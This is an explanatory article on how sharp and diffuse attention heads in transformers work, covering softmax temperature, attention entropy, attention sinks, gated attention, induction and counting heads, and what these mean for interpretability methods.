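# Sharp and diffuse attention in transformers, and what each does to interpretability

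## How an attention head works and what it means to say it selects a token

Transformers are the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Its attention heads move information between these vectors, and so from one part of the text to another. GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and Llama-3-8B has 32 in each of its 32 layers.

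At each token, an attention head gives every token available to it an attention weight, with the weights summing to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted average of information from those tokens. Attention is sharp when most of the weight is on one or a few tokens, and diffuse when it is spread over many. Researchers who explain a model's behaviour tend to describe a head by the token with the largest weight, and write that it "attends to" the previous word or the subject of the sentence. This treats the head as if it selected a token, although it computes an average that gets closer to a selection as attention gets sharper.

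### One head on four tokens

Models that generate text use causal masking, which limits each token to drawing on itself and the tokens before it. In the text "green tea and green", with one token per word, a head processing the last token can therefore draw on all four.

The head has three matrices that the model learned in training. It multiplies the last token's vector by the first matrix to get a query. It multiplies every token's vector by the other two to get a key and a value for each token. Queries, keys and values often have 64 or 128 entries in real models, but this example uses two. Suppose the query is (2, 1) and the keys and values are as follows.

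| Token | Key | Logit | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |
| tea | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.76 | (0, 1) |
| and | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.04 | (1, 1) |
| green | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |

The attention logit of a token is the dot product of the query with that token's key. For "tea" it is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. (Standard transformers also divide by the square root of the key's length, which, as Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain, keeps the training signal through softmax from vanishing. The example leaves this constant out.)

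A normaliser, usually softmax, then turns the logits into weights that sum to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Here the exponentials are 2.7, 20.1, 1 and 2.7, which sum to 26.5, so "tea" gets a weight of 20.1 / 26.5 = 0.76.

Next the head averages the values with these weights, which gives (0.24, 0.80). If it had selected only "tea", with a weight of 1, the result would have been (0, 1). An output matrix then turns this short vector into one as long as the token's own vector, so that the model can add the two. If the output matrix maps (a, b) to (a, b, a + b), the head adds (0.24, 0.80, 1.04) to the vector of the last "green", and later layers take the sum as input.

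*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that these steps can be separated into two parts. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information moves and how it affects the destination token. An attention weight therefore describes only the first part.

### Temperature, hard attention and entropy

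Dividing every logit by a number before softmax changes how sharp the weights are. This number is the temperature, θ in the notation of Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\theta}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\theta}}$$

Here z_j is the logit of token j and α_j is its weight. The weights go from flat to sharp as the temperature falls, because a lower temperature increases the differences between the scaled logits.

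Attention entropy puts a number on the result. It is H = −Σ α_j ln α_j, which is zero when one token has all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture: it is the effective number of tokens, that is, how many equally weighted tokens would give the same entropy. For the example:

| Temperature | Weights (green, tea, and, green) | Average of values | Entropy | Effective number of tokens |
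|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.188, 0.510, 0.114, 0.188 | (0.49, 0.62) | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.102, 0.757, 0.038, 0.102 | (0.24, 0.80) | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.018, 0.962, 0.002, 0.018 | (0.04, 0.96) | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Limit at 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The last row is hard attention, in which the head picks the token with the largest logit and ignores the rest. Softmax approaches this limit without reaching it. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a softmax weight can never be exactly 0 unless a mask blocks the token, or exactly 1 unless there is only one token to choose from. Even at a temperature of 0.1, the three other tokens in the example share about four billionths of the weight.

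Ties for the highest logit complicate the low-temperature limit. Yang and colleagues define one kind of hard attention that gives all the weight to the leftmost or rightmost tied token, and another that splits it evenly among the tied tokens. Near-ties matter more in practice. A lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) shows that when the two highest logits differ by δ, the top token's share of the attention is close to 1/(1 + e^(−δ/θ)) at low temperature θ. With a gap of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1, the split is 73% to 27%. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates attention on one token quickly only if that token's logit is clearly the highest.

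### Sharp attention and sparse attention

Attention is sparse when many weights are exactly zero. It can be sparse without being sharp, or the reverse, but the two are easily confused because both suggest that a head uses few tokens.

In a context of 1,000 tokens, a head that gives 100 tokens a weight of 0.01 each and the other 900 a weight of zero is sparse, but it is also diffuse, with an effective number of tokens of 100. A softmax head that puts 0.97 on one token and spreads 0.03 evenly over the other 999 has no zero weights, but its effective number of tokens is about 1.4.

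Softmax gives every token a nonzero weight because, on the standard account set out in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), its weights maximise the average logit plus the entropy. Maximising the average logit alone would put all the weight on the top token, but the entropy term favours spreading it, so every token gets some. Other normalisers, such as sparsemax, replace the entropy term with one that permits exact zeros. If only s tokens have nonzero weight, the entropy cannot exceed ln s, a bound that Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) use to analyse long inputs in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. Zeros therefore limit how diffuse a head can be without guaranteeing that it is sharp.

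### Explanations that name a token

The oldest explanations of this kind are pictures of the attention weights. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) printed grids in which the brightness of each cell showed the weight of an English word in producing a French one. Later work displayed the weights as a heat map over the input text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) show a heat map for a negative film review in which the word "waste" stands out. They constructed a different set of weights, emphasizing other words, that left the prediction essentially unchanged, so the heat map alone is weak evidence for the conclusion they call tempting, that "waste" produced the verdict. Their classifier was a recurrent network with one attention layer on top, a much simpler use of attention than a transformer's.

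A more ambitious explanation includes the rule the head follows as well as the token it selects. The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in small transformers. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head puts its weight on the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. In "green tea and green", the head puts its weight on "tea" and raises the probability that "tea" comes next.

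The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it forward, so the vector at "tea" also records that "green" came before. The induction head builds its keys from these vectors, so the query at the last "green" matches the key at "tea", and the value and output matrices pass "tea" on to the prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this behavior that applies to any model. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must show prefix matching (attention to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence) and copying (an output that makes the attended token more likely). *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports another kind of induction head, which copies whole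 words and their meanings rather than single tokens.

### Tests of an explanation

A heat map or a rule is a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the model. The usual vocabulary is as follows.

- A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a given task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found one of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
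- Ablation removes a component and measures the damage. Researchers set its output to zero or, more often now, to its average over many inputs, because later layers may rely on that average.
- Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving activations from "The Louvre is in", inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and watching whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.
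- Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For a circuit, Wang and colleagues measure it by whether the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model.

The results of all these tests depend partly on the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that a circuit's score depends on how the experimenter ablates everything outside it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that patching one place at a time misses some interactions between places. In its idealised setting, where connections are affine (linear plus a constant), the method cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of possible interaction when there are two places, and 71.4%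 when there are five.

### What "the head attends to X" leaves out

Softmax gives every unmasked token a weight above zero, so saying that a head selects one token always omits part of the average. The omitted share varies widely among heads with the same kind of label. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the Name Mover Heads, which copy the name "Mary" to the output, give the correct name an average weight of 0.59, and the remaining 41% goes to other tokens.

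For induction heads the usual measure is the average weight on the token that followed the earlier copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it on a sequence of N tokens that occurs twice in a row. Token number t of the second copy stands at position N + t, and its target stands at position t + 1, so the score is

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \alpha_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

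with α_{N+t, t+1} for the weight that the first of these two positions gives to the second. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, computed a score of this type for every head in Llama-3-8B. About 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The procedure in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) accepts every head above 0.3 and can accept heads down to 0.1, so "induction head" may describe a head with nine tenths of its weight somewhere else. The average also hides a distinction. A score of 0.3 fits a head that always gives the target 0.3, and it fits a head that gives the target nearly everything three times in ten.

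The omitted weight need not matter. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head that finds no match often puts its weight on a default token with a small value vector, now called an attention sink. They therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector when they visualize attention. Later layers can also remove the effect of leftover weight. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that if every entry of the values is −1, 0 or 1, a weight above two thirds on the target lets the next layer recover what hard attention would have delivered. The four-token example meets that condition at temperature 1. Rounding entries below one third to 0 and those above it to 1 turns (0.24, 0.80) into (0, 1), the value of "tea". At temperature 2, the same rule turns (0.49, 0.62) into (1, 1), the value of "and". Trained models do not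 restrict their values to three numbers, so the theorem shows that leftover weight can be harmless, but not how often it is.

Interventions give more direct evidence of what a head contributes. Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples and asked it whether a four-letter sequence repeated a pair of letters, a task where guessing scores 50%. The intact model scored 91.3%. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy to 59.7%, while ablating an equal number of random heads reduced it to 85.9%. They then left the induction heads in place and blocked only the attention weights that the induction rule describes. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, most of the drop caused by ablating the heads entirely. For this task, the induction label seems to capture most of what the heads contribute, although the block also shifts the freed weight onto other tokens, so it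 does more than remove the induction pattern.

A large weight does not guarantee a matching effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prefix matching and on copying, and only seven heads ranked in the top 5% (about 51 heads) on both. Even a weight of 1.0 would not explain why the head selected that token. In "green tea and green", the induction head attends to "tea" because an earlier head marked "tea" as the successor of "green", but the induction head's weights do not show that earlier step.

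### Three claims about sharp attention

Discussions of sharp attention tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that it is easier to interpret, that it is more brittle, and that it makes a model less capable.

"Easier to interpret" can mean at least four things. The attention heat map may be easier to read. The highlighted tokens may be the ones that caused the prediction. The circuit for a task may be smaller, with fewer heads and fewer attention edges (query-key pairs through which information passes). Or a person may be able to extract a program from the weights and follow it by hand. A model can be easier to interpret in one of these senses but not in another, as the film review's readable but replaceable heat map indicates.

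The worry about brittleness has a mathematical basis. Yang and colleagues start from a 2020 result by Hahn, which covers softmax transformers with a fixed set of parameters, bounded position information and sufficiently smooth operations on each token. In these models, changing one token of an input of length n shifts the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With hard attention, the shift can stay the same size however long the input is. This sensitivity is a weakness when the changed token is a typing error, but a model needs it to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, because changing any symbol can reverse the answer.

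Capability also depends on the task. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of its inputs. The maximum of a list is sharp, and a head that can only pick one token is well suited to computing it. Such a head cannot compute the average in one step, because the average depends on every input. The 2014 translation paper gives a smaller example, in which "the man" becomes "l'homme" in French. Pairing each French word with a single English one would match "l'" with "the", but "the" can also become "le", "la" or "les", and the right choice depends on the word that follows. The model put weight on both English words and translated the phrase correctly.

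## How concentrated attention is in trained models

Attention heads in trained models range from putting nearly all their weight on one token to spreading it almost evenly over the whole context, often within the same model. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers use different measures, average them over different things, and test on texts of different lengths. Many heads also put most of their weight on an attention sink, which makes them look sharp on almost every measure even when they select no relevant token.

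### Measures of concentration

The usual measures of concentration are attention entropy and its exponential, the effective number of tokens. Both depend only on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens receive them, so a head with an effective number of 3 may be combining three names or three commas.

The share of weight on the top *k* tokens is easier to read. A top-1 share of 0.6 means that one token has 60% of the weight. But the choice of *k* is arbitrary, and the measure doesn't show how the head distributes the rest. Some researchers instead fix a share and count the tokens it takes to reach it. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to check that low entropy corresponds to few supporting tokens.

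All of these use the weights alone. The correction that Elhage and colleagues use, multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector, still ignores direction, so two long value vectors that point in opposite directions both count as large although they cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction as well. If ṽ_j is the value of token j after the output matrix, and o is the output, the contribution of token j is

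$$c_j = \frac{\langle o, \alpha_j \tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o\|^2} = \alpha_j\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o\|}\,\cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

The contributions sum to 1, and a token whose value vector points against the output has a negative contribution. In the "green tea and green" example at temperature 1, "and" has a weight of 0.04 and each "green" has a weight of 0.10, but each of the three tokens contributes about 0.07. This is because the value vector of "and" is 1.7 times as long as that of "green" and closer to the direction of the output.

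Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well attention weight, length and cosine predict a token's contribution to the output of a whole attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone accounts for 45% of the variance. Multiplying it by length raises this to 58%, while multiplying it by the cosine instead raises it to 83%. The common practice of weighting by length therefore leaves out the more important factor. For the first token in the text, the attention weight alone accounts for only 8% of the variance.

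### How context length and averaging distort entropy

The maximum entropy, ln n for n tokens, rises with the length of the text. An entropy of 2 nats, or 7.4 effective tokens, is close to the maximum in a ten-token sentence but indicates fairly sharp attention in a 10,000-token document. Li and colleagues therefore divide the entropy by ln n, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

Normalising entropy this way can overcorrect for context length. A head that always divides its weight equally among five tokens scores 0.35 in a context of 100 tokens and 0.17 in one of 10,000, even though its behaviour is the same. The effective number of tokens is the context length raised to the power of the normalised entropy, so a score of 0.5 means 10 tokens in the short context and 100 in the long one. Raw entropy suits a head that uses a fixed number of tokens, and normalised entropy suits one that attends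 to more tokens as the context grows. Researchers seldom know in advance which kind they have, so it helps to report the context length with either figure.

Averaging causes further trouble:

- Under causal masking, early tokens have few others to draw on. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly at every position has an average entropy of 5.94 nats, and not the 6.93 nats of the last position. The corresponding effective numbers are 378 and 1,024.
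- Li and colleagues average the weights of all heads in a layer before they compute the entropy. If 32 heads each put all their weight on a different token, every head has an entropy of zero, but the averaged weights have an effective number of 32. This procedure can describe a layer, but it hides sharp heads.
- The exponential of an average entropy is a geometric mean of effective numbers, which a few very diffuse positions affect less than they would an ordinary mean.

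Attention entropy is also distinct from the model's uncertainty about the next token. In Li and colleagues' data from Qwen3 models, the two were only weakly correlated (−0.19 across 97,995 generated tokens). A model may attend to a single earlier number and still be uncertain about the next step in a calculation, or attend to a whole paragraph when the next word is predictable.

### BERT as an early case

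BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It has no causal mask, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019).

Four heads focused sharply on the previous token, giving it more than half their weight on average, and five others did the same with the next token. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, were diffuse. They typically put at most 10% of their weight on any single word, so their output was roughly an average of the whole passage. In the last layer, attention from the special token whose vector BERT uses to judge whether two passages belong together had an entropy of 3.89 nats, or 49 effective tokens.

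In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention went to the separators, tokens that follow each passage and have no meaning of their own. With two separators in 128 tokens, an even spread would have given them about 1/64. Clark and colleagues found evidence against the idea that separators gather information about the passage for other heads to collect. If they did, heads processing a separator should attend broadly, but those heads put more than 90% of their weight on the separators themselves.

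*What Does BERT Look At?* suggests that a head attends to the separator token as a "no-op" when the head's function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words other than nouns it attends mostly to the separator. Gradients also fit this explanation, since from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention weight on separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions.

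### Current open models

In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded attention entropy at every layer of four small recent models as they answered the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The effective numbers below are the exponentials of the paper's average entropies.

| Model | Average entropy (nats) | Effective tokens, average | Sharpest layer | Most diffuse layer | Average answer length (tokens) |
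|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.81 | 6.1 | 2.8 (layer 3) | 16.2 (layer 1) | 360 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.40 | 11.0 | 3.7 (layer 18) | 21.1 (layer 9) | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.90 | 6.7 | 3.3 (layer 1) | 11.6 (layer 8) | 26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.97 | 7.1 | 2.3 (layer 25) | 23.4 (layer 2) | 431 |

Attention concentration varies far more between the layers of a single model than between the averages of the four models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the most diffuse layer has ten times as many effective tokens as the sharpest.

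Adeseye and colleagues attribute the different averages to strategy, with Gemma scanning broadly and DeepSeek focusing narrowly. This is doubtful because the answers differed greatly in length, with DeepSeek averaging 26 tokens and Qwen 431. They also found that entropy rose in all four models between the first and last fifth of an answer, by 0.28 to 0.72 nats. A rough correction, dividing by the logarithm of the average context length at each stage, removes most of the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek and most of the rise within answers. The corrected entropy goes from 0.33 to 0.36 in Llama, from 0.59 to 0.53 in Gemma, and from 0.60 to 0.56 in DeepSeek, and stays at 0.37 in Qwen. On this scale, DeepSeek is about as diffuse as Gemma, and attention does not consistently spread as the answer goes on.

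In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured each head's normalised attention entropy at the last input token. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, which has 448 heads, on eleven tasks with average input lengths from 78 to 3,760 tokens. Four heads, all in the first two layers, scored above 0.5 on every task, and three heads, in layers 4, 25 and 28, always scored below 0.06. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 9 effective tokens when the input is 78 tokens long and 61 when it is 3,760, while a score of 0.06 corresponds to 1.3 and 1.6.

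The three low-entropy heads mostly attended to a sink or to nearby tokens. Disabling all three lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 27 to 25. Disabling random sets of three or four heads gave scores of 20 to 25, so these very sharp heads were no more important to the task than others. Disabling the four high-entropy heads lowered the score to 5. Some of that damage may come from their position, since three of the four are in layer 1 and no random set included more than one head from that layer.

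Average attention entropy per layer followed a similar pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on all eleven tasks. It fell steeply in the first layers, rose and fell again through the middle, and rose once more before a final drop. The DeepSeek model in the table above does not fit this pattern, because its first layer is its sharpest. Chen and colleagues also found that the two Qwen3 models have very similar entropies head by head, which they attribute to the models' shared layout of 28 layers with 16 heads each. But the two models also belong to the same family, so similar training may be part of the reason.

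Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, trained GPT-2 small from scratch on computer code and found that about 90% of its heads had an entropy between a quarter and three quarters of the maximum. This maximum is the highest entropy observed in any head, not ln n, so the result shows that few heads are extreme compared with the others, but not how many tokens a head uses. If the most diffuse head had an entropy of 4 nats, the middle range would be 2.7 to 20 effective tokens. If it had 2 nats, the range would be 1.6 to 4.5. Jha and Reagen treat this spread as normal for a well-trained model, in contrast to models in which many heads collapse to near-zero entropy and training becomes unstable.

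Some heads come close to hard attention. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy query by query and found heads that stayed below about 0.00001 nats throughout. A head with entropy that low puts all but roughly a millionth of its weight on one token. Entropy does not measure whether that token is informative.

### How much weight well-known heads put on their target

Heads that researchers cite as examples of a clear function often attend less sharply than their names suggest. The Name Mover Heads give the correct name an average weight of 0.59 across the heads and many generated sentences. The same circuit contains S-Inhibition Heads, which stop the Name Movers from choosing the repeated name. Wang and colleagues report that these heads attend to the second occurrence of that name with an average weight of 0.51.

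Attention patterns that put a weight of 0.59 on one token can have quite different entropies, depending on where the rest of the weight goes. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma. If the remaining 0.41 all went to one other token, the effective number of tokens would be 2.0. If the head spread it evenly over the other 13, the effective number would be 5.6.

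Wang and colleagues named the "name mover" heads for what they do when all their attention is on a name. To test for copying, they computed what each head would output in that case, and over 95% of the time the name was among the five tokens the output favoured most. They also found that, across 500 examples, the actual attention weight on a name correlated at more than 0.81 with how strongly the head's output pointed towards that name. "Name mover" is thus a reasonable description of the function, even though a typical output contains much besides the name.

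Clark and colleagues report that BERT's attention head for direct objects finds the right word 86.8% of the time. They excluded special tokens and took the word with the largest remaining weight as the head's answer, so the head's grammatical label doesn't show how much weight it puts on the right word. A head could put 0.9 on the separator token, 0.06 on the verb and the rest elsewhere, and still be counted as correct.

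Heads that attend by position can be much sharper. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small attends to the previous token, and Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, describes it as "really sharp", with an attention pattern almost perfectly one step off the diagonal. Finding the previous token requires no comparison of meanings, which may partly explain the head's precision.

### Why low entropy is not evidence of selection

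Consider a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token of a text and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 1,000 more. Each of those gets 0.0001, and the entropy is

$$H = -0.9\ln 0.9 - 1000 \times 0.0001\ln 0.0001 \approx 0.09 + 0.92 \approx 1.02$$

The effective number is 2.8, so by this measure the head is sharper than the average in any of the small models above. But if the first token is a sink, nearly all of the head's output comes from an even average over 1,000 tokens.

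| Measure | Value for this head |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.02 nats |
| Entropy divided by ln n | 0.15 |
| Effective number of tokens | 2.8 |
| Share of the top token | 0.90 |
| Effective number, weights multiplied by value length (first value a hundredth as long as the others) | about 750 |
| Effective number without the first token | 1,000 |

The example exaggerates a difference that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured in Llama models. They computed the average entropy of the heads with and without the first token.

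| Model | With the first token | Effective tokens | Without it | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 1.40 nats | 4.1 | 2.42 nats | 11.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 1.21 nats | 3.4 | 2.54 nats | 12.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1.21 nats | 3.4 | 2.61 nats | 13.6 |

Leaving out the first token multiplies the effective number of attended tokens by about three to four. Attention looks sharper in the two larger models than in the smallest when the first token is included, but becomes more diffuse as the models get larger when it is left out. The first token makes much less difference when attention is weighted by the length of the value vectors. The 8-billion-parameter model then has an entropy of 2.30 nats with the first token and 2.58 without it.

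A heat map has the same problem as the entropy. When a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens, an ordinary heat map shows bright columns for those tokens and little else. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of code models. A few tokens had so much of the weight that training on the raw maps gave corrupted reconstructions. The image model recovered the main patterns only after the researchers took the logarithm of the weights.

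### Why sinks form and how to find them

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Spreading the weight evenly would not bring the head's output close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of tokens after the first tend to point in a common direction, with an average pairwise cosine of about 0.2. If they all had the same length, an even average over many of them would be about 0.45 times as long as a single one, so the head would add the same irrelevant vector to every token.

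An attention head can produce almost no output by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a very short value vector. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, find that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several models with ordinary softmax attention. Every later token can also attend to the first token, because causal masking never hides it.

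The simplest way to identify a sink is to look for a large weight on the first token, but this misses sinks elsewhere, such as BERT's separators. The length of the value vector distinguishes a sink from an informative token that happens to come first. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sinks from their tests of token importance by looking for tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the beginning-of-sequence marker, which can also identify sinks later in the text. A more direct method is to change the weight or the value of the suspected sink and see whether the predictions change.

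Such interventions have given partly conflicting results. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero and report a negligible loss of performance. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shortened the same vector in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, and found that prediction got steadily worse. They conclude that the sink actively suppresses information, because its value vector points slightly against those of other tokens (a cosine of about −0.2) and cancels part of what many small attention weights let through.

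Their geometric model shows how. Let α be the weight on the sink, a the length of its value, κ the average length of the other values and γ their average dot product with the sink's value. The length of the output is then approximately

$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 a^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

When γ is negative, the output is smallest at a sink weight below 1. Suppose the sink's value is a fifth as long as the others and has a cosine of −0.2 with them. The output is then smallest at a weight of 0.93, where it is about 7% shorter than at full weight. With numbers like these, the cancellation is modest, and error can rise steadily even though the total effect is small. Treating a sink as empty is a fair approximation when describing what a head selects, but deleting it from the model is less safe. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) similarly warns about studies that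 exclude special tokens, because attention to them may matter when the model runs.

### Learned sink logits and gated attention

If the sink's value is treated as zero, the output of a head separates into two factors:

$$o = (1-\alpha_s)\sum_{j \neq s} \tilde\alpha_j v_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_s}$$

Here α_s is the weight on the sink, and the rescaled weights of the other tokens sum to 1. Fu and colleagues call 1 − α_s an implicit gate because it controls how strongly the head contributes. The rescaled weights determine the mixture. In the example with 1,001 tokens, the gate is 0.1 and the mixture has an effective number of 1,000. Reporting both numbers avoids the confusion that a single entropy causes.

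Some recent models provide the gate directly, so that no real token has to serve as a sink. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V4 give each head a learned sink logit. It adds one term to the denominator of softmax and has no value vector:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{s}}$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1. With a sink logit of 3 in the "green tea and green" example, the weight on "tea" falls from 0.76 to 0.43 and all four weights sum to 0.57, but their proportions stay the same. Computing the entropy of such a head requires either rescaling the weights first or counting the sink as an extra token, and the two methods give different values.

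Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gated attention, which leaves softmax unchanged but multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. When this number is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

Fu and colleagues found no sink on the first token in plots from models of both kinds. They argue that this also improves retrieval. In ordinary models, the queries have to stay close to the first token's key while the other keys stay away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish between informative tokens. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional projections of queries and keys, which suggests this explanation but does not establish it. All the entropies reported above come from models without these mechanisms and may not carry over to models that have them.

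Models without an attention sink still have idle heads. When Fu and colleagues averaged the implicit or explicit gate of every head in Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next, they found that a few heads in each layer were consistently active and many were nearly inactive. In an ordinary model, an idle head is easy to recognise by the bright column on the first token in its attention map. With gated attention, an idle head can have an apparently meaningful pattern of weights while its gate is almost closed, so the attention map has to be read together with the gate.

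## What heads with diffuse attention compute, and how they can be explained

A head that spreads its weight over hundreds of tokens can compute something precise, because an average over many tokens contains information that no single token has. Diffuse heads count things, estimate how often one word follows another, and summarise the style of a text. Naming the token with the largest weight doesn't explain such a head. Researchers have built better tools, but these explain a head's attention logits more fully than the weights softmax computes from them.

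### Counting with an average

Suppose a head gives all n tokens the same logit, so that each gets a weight of 1/n. Its value is 1 for tokens with some feature, such as being a comma, and 0 for the rest. If k tokens are commas, the head's output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, v_j = \frac{k}{n}$$

A head that attends equally to every token can compute the fraction of tokens that are commas. In a text of 200 tokens with 12 commas, it gives each token a weight of 0.005 and returns 0.06. A head with all its weight on one token could only return 0 or 1. Lowering the softmax temperature doesn't change the equal weights, because equal logits stay equal when divided by the same number. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) points out that in this case softmax at any temperature gives the same weights as hard attention that splits its weight among tied tokens.

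Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, prove that uniform attention with causal masking can compute, at each position i, the number of tokens so far that meet a yes-or-no condition, divided by i + 1. (The extra 1 counts a marker at the start of the text.) These fractions are enough for many tasks, because comparing two fractions with the same denominator gives the same result as comparing the counts. For example, to check whether parentheses balance, a transformer can compare the fractions of opening and closing parentheses at every position, then use a second averaging step to check that the closing ones never outnumbered the opening ones.

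A head can also recover the count if it has a sink. Suppose it gives a logit of 0 to the start marker and to every comma, and a very low logit to everything else. With k commas, the weight on the marker is about 1/(1 + k), which is 1/2 for one comma and 1/13 for twelve, so later layers can recover k from it. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) reports that trained models do this, using the weight on the first token as a proxy for how often the current token occurs. Without the marker, the weights on the commas would sum to about 1 however many there were, which would hide the count.

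*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) finds counting rules in GPT-2 small, some of them in the first layer. The output of a counting rule depends on how many tokens match, so an explanation that pairs one query feature with one key feature misses it.

Looking for a selected token can lead to a wrong explanation even when the head's function is clear. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had an AI agent describe heads whose function was already known. One head computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x" by attending evenly to all previous positions. The agent identified the running fraction correctly but added that the head attends preferentially to the "x" tokens. Preferential attention would make the head overstate the fraction, and a head that attended only to "x" tokens would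 always return 1.

### Averages over matching tokens

Attention can be selective and diffuse at the same time. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) describes a small model with four heads and a context of 5,000 tokens, about half of which have the same tag as the query. Uniform attention would give each token a weight of 0.0002. Two of the heads instead give about 0.0004 to each matching token and almost nothing to the others. If these heads spread their weight evenly over the matching tokens, the effective number of tokens is 2,500 and the normalised entropy is 0.92, close to the value of 1 for uniform attention, even though the heads exclude half the context.

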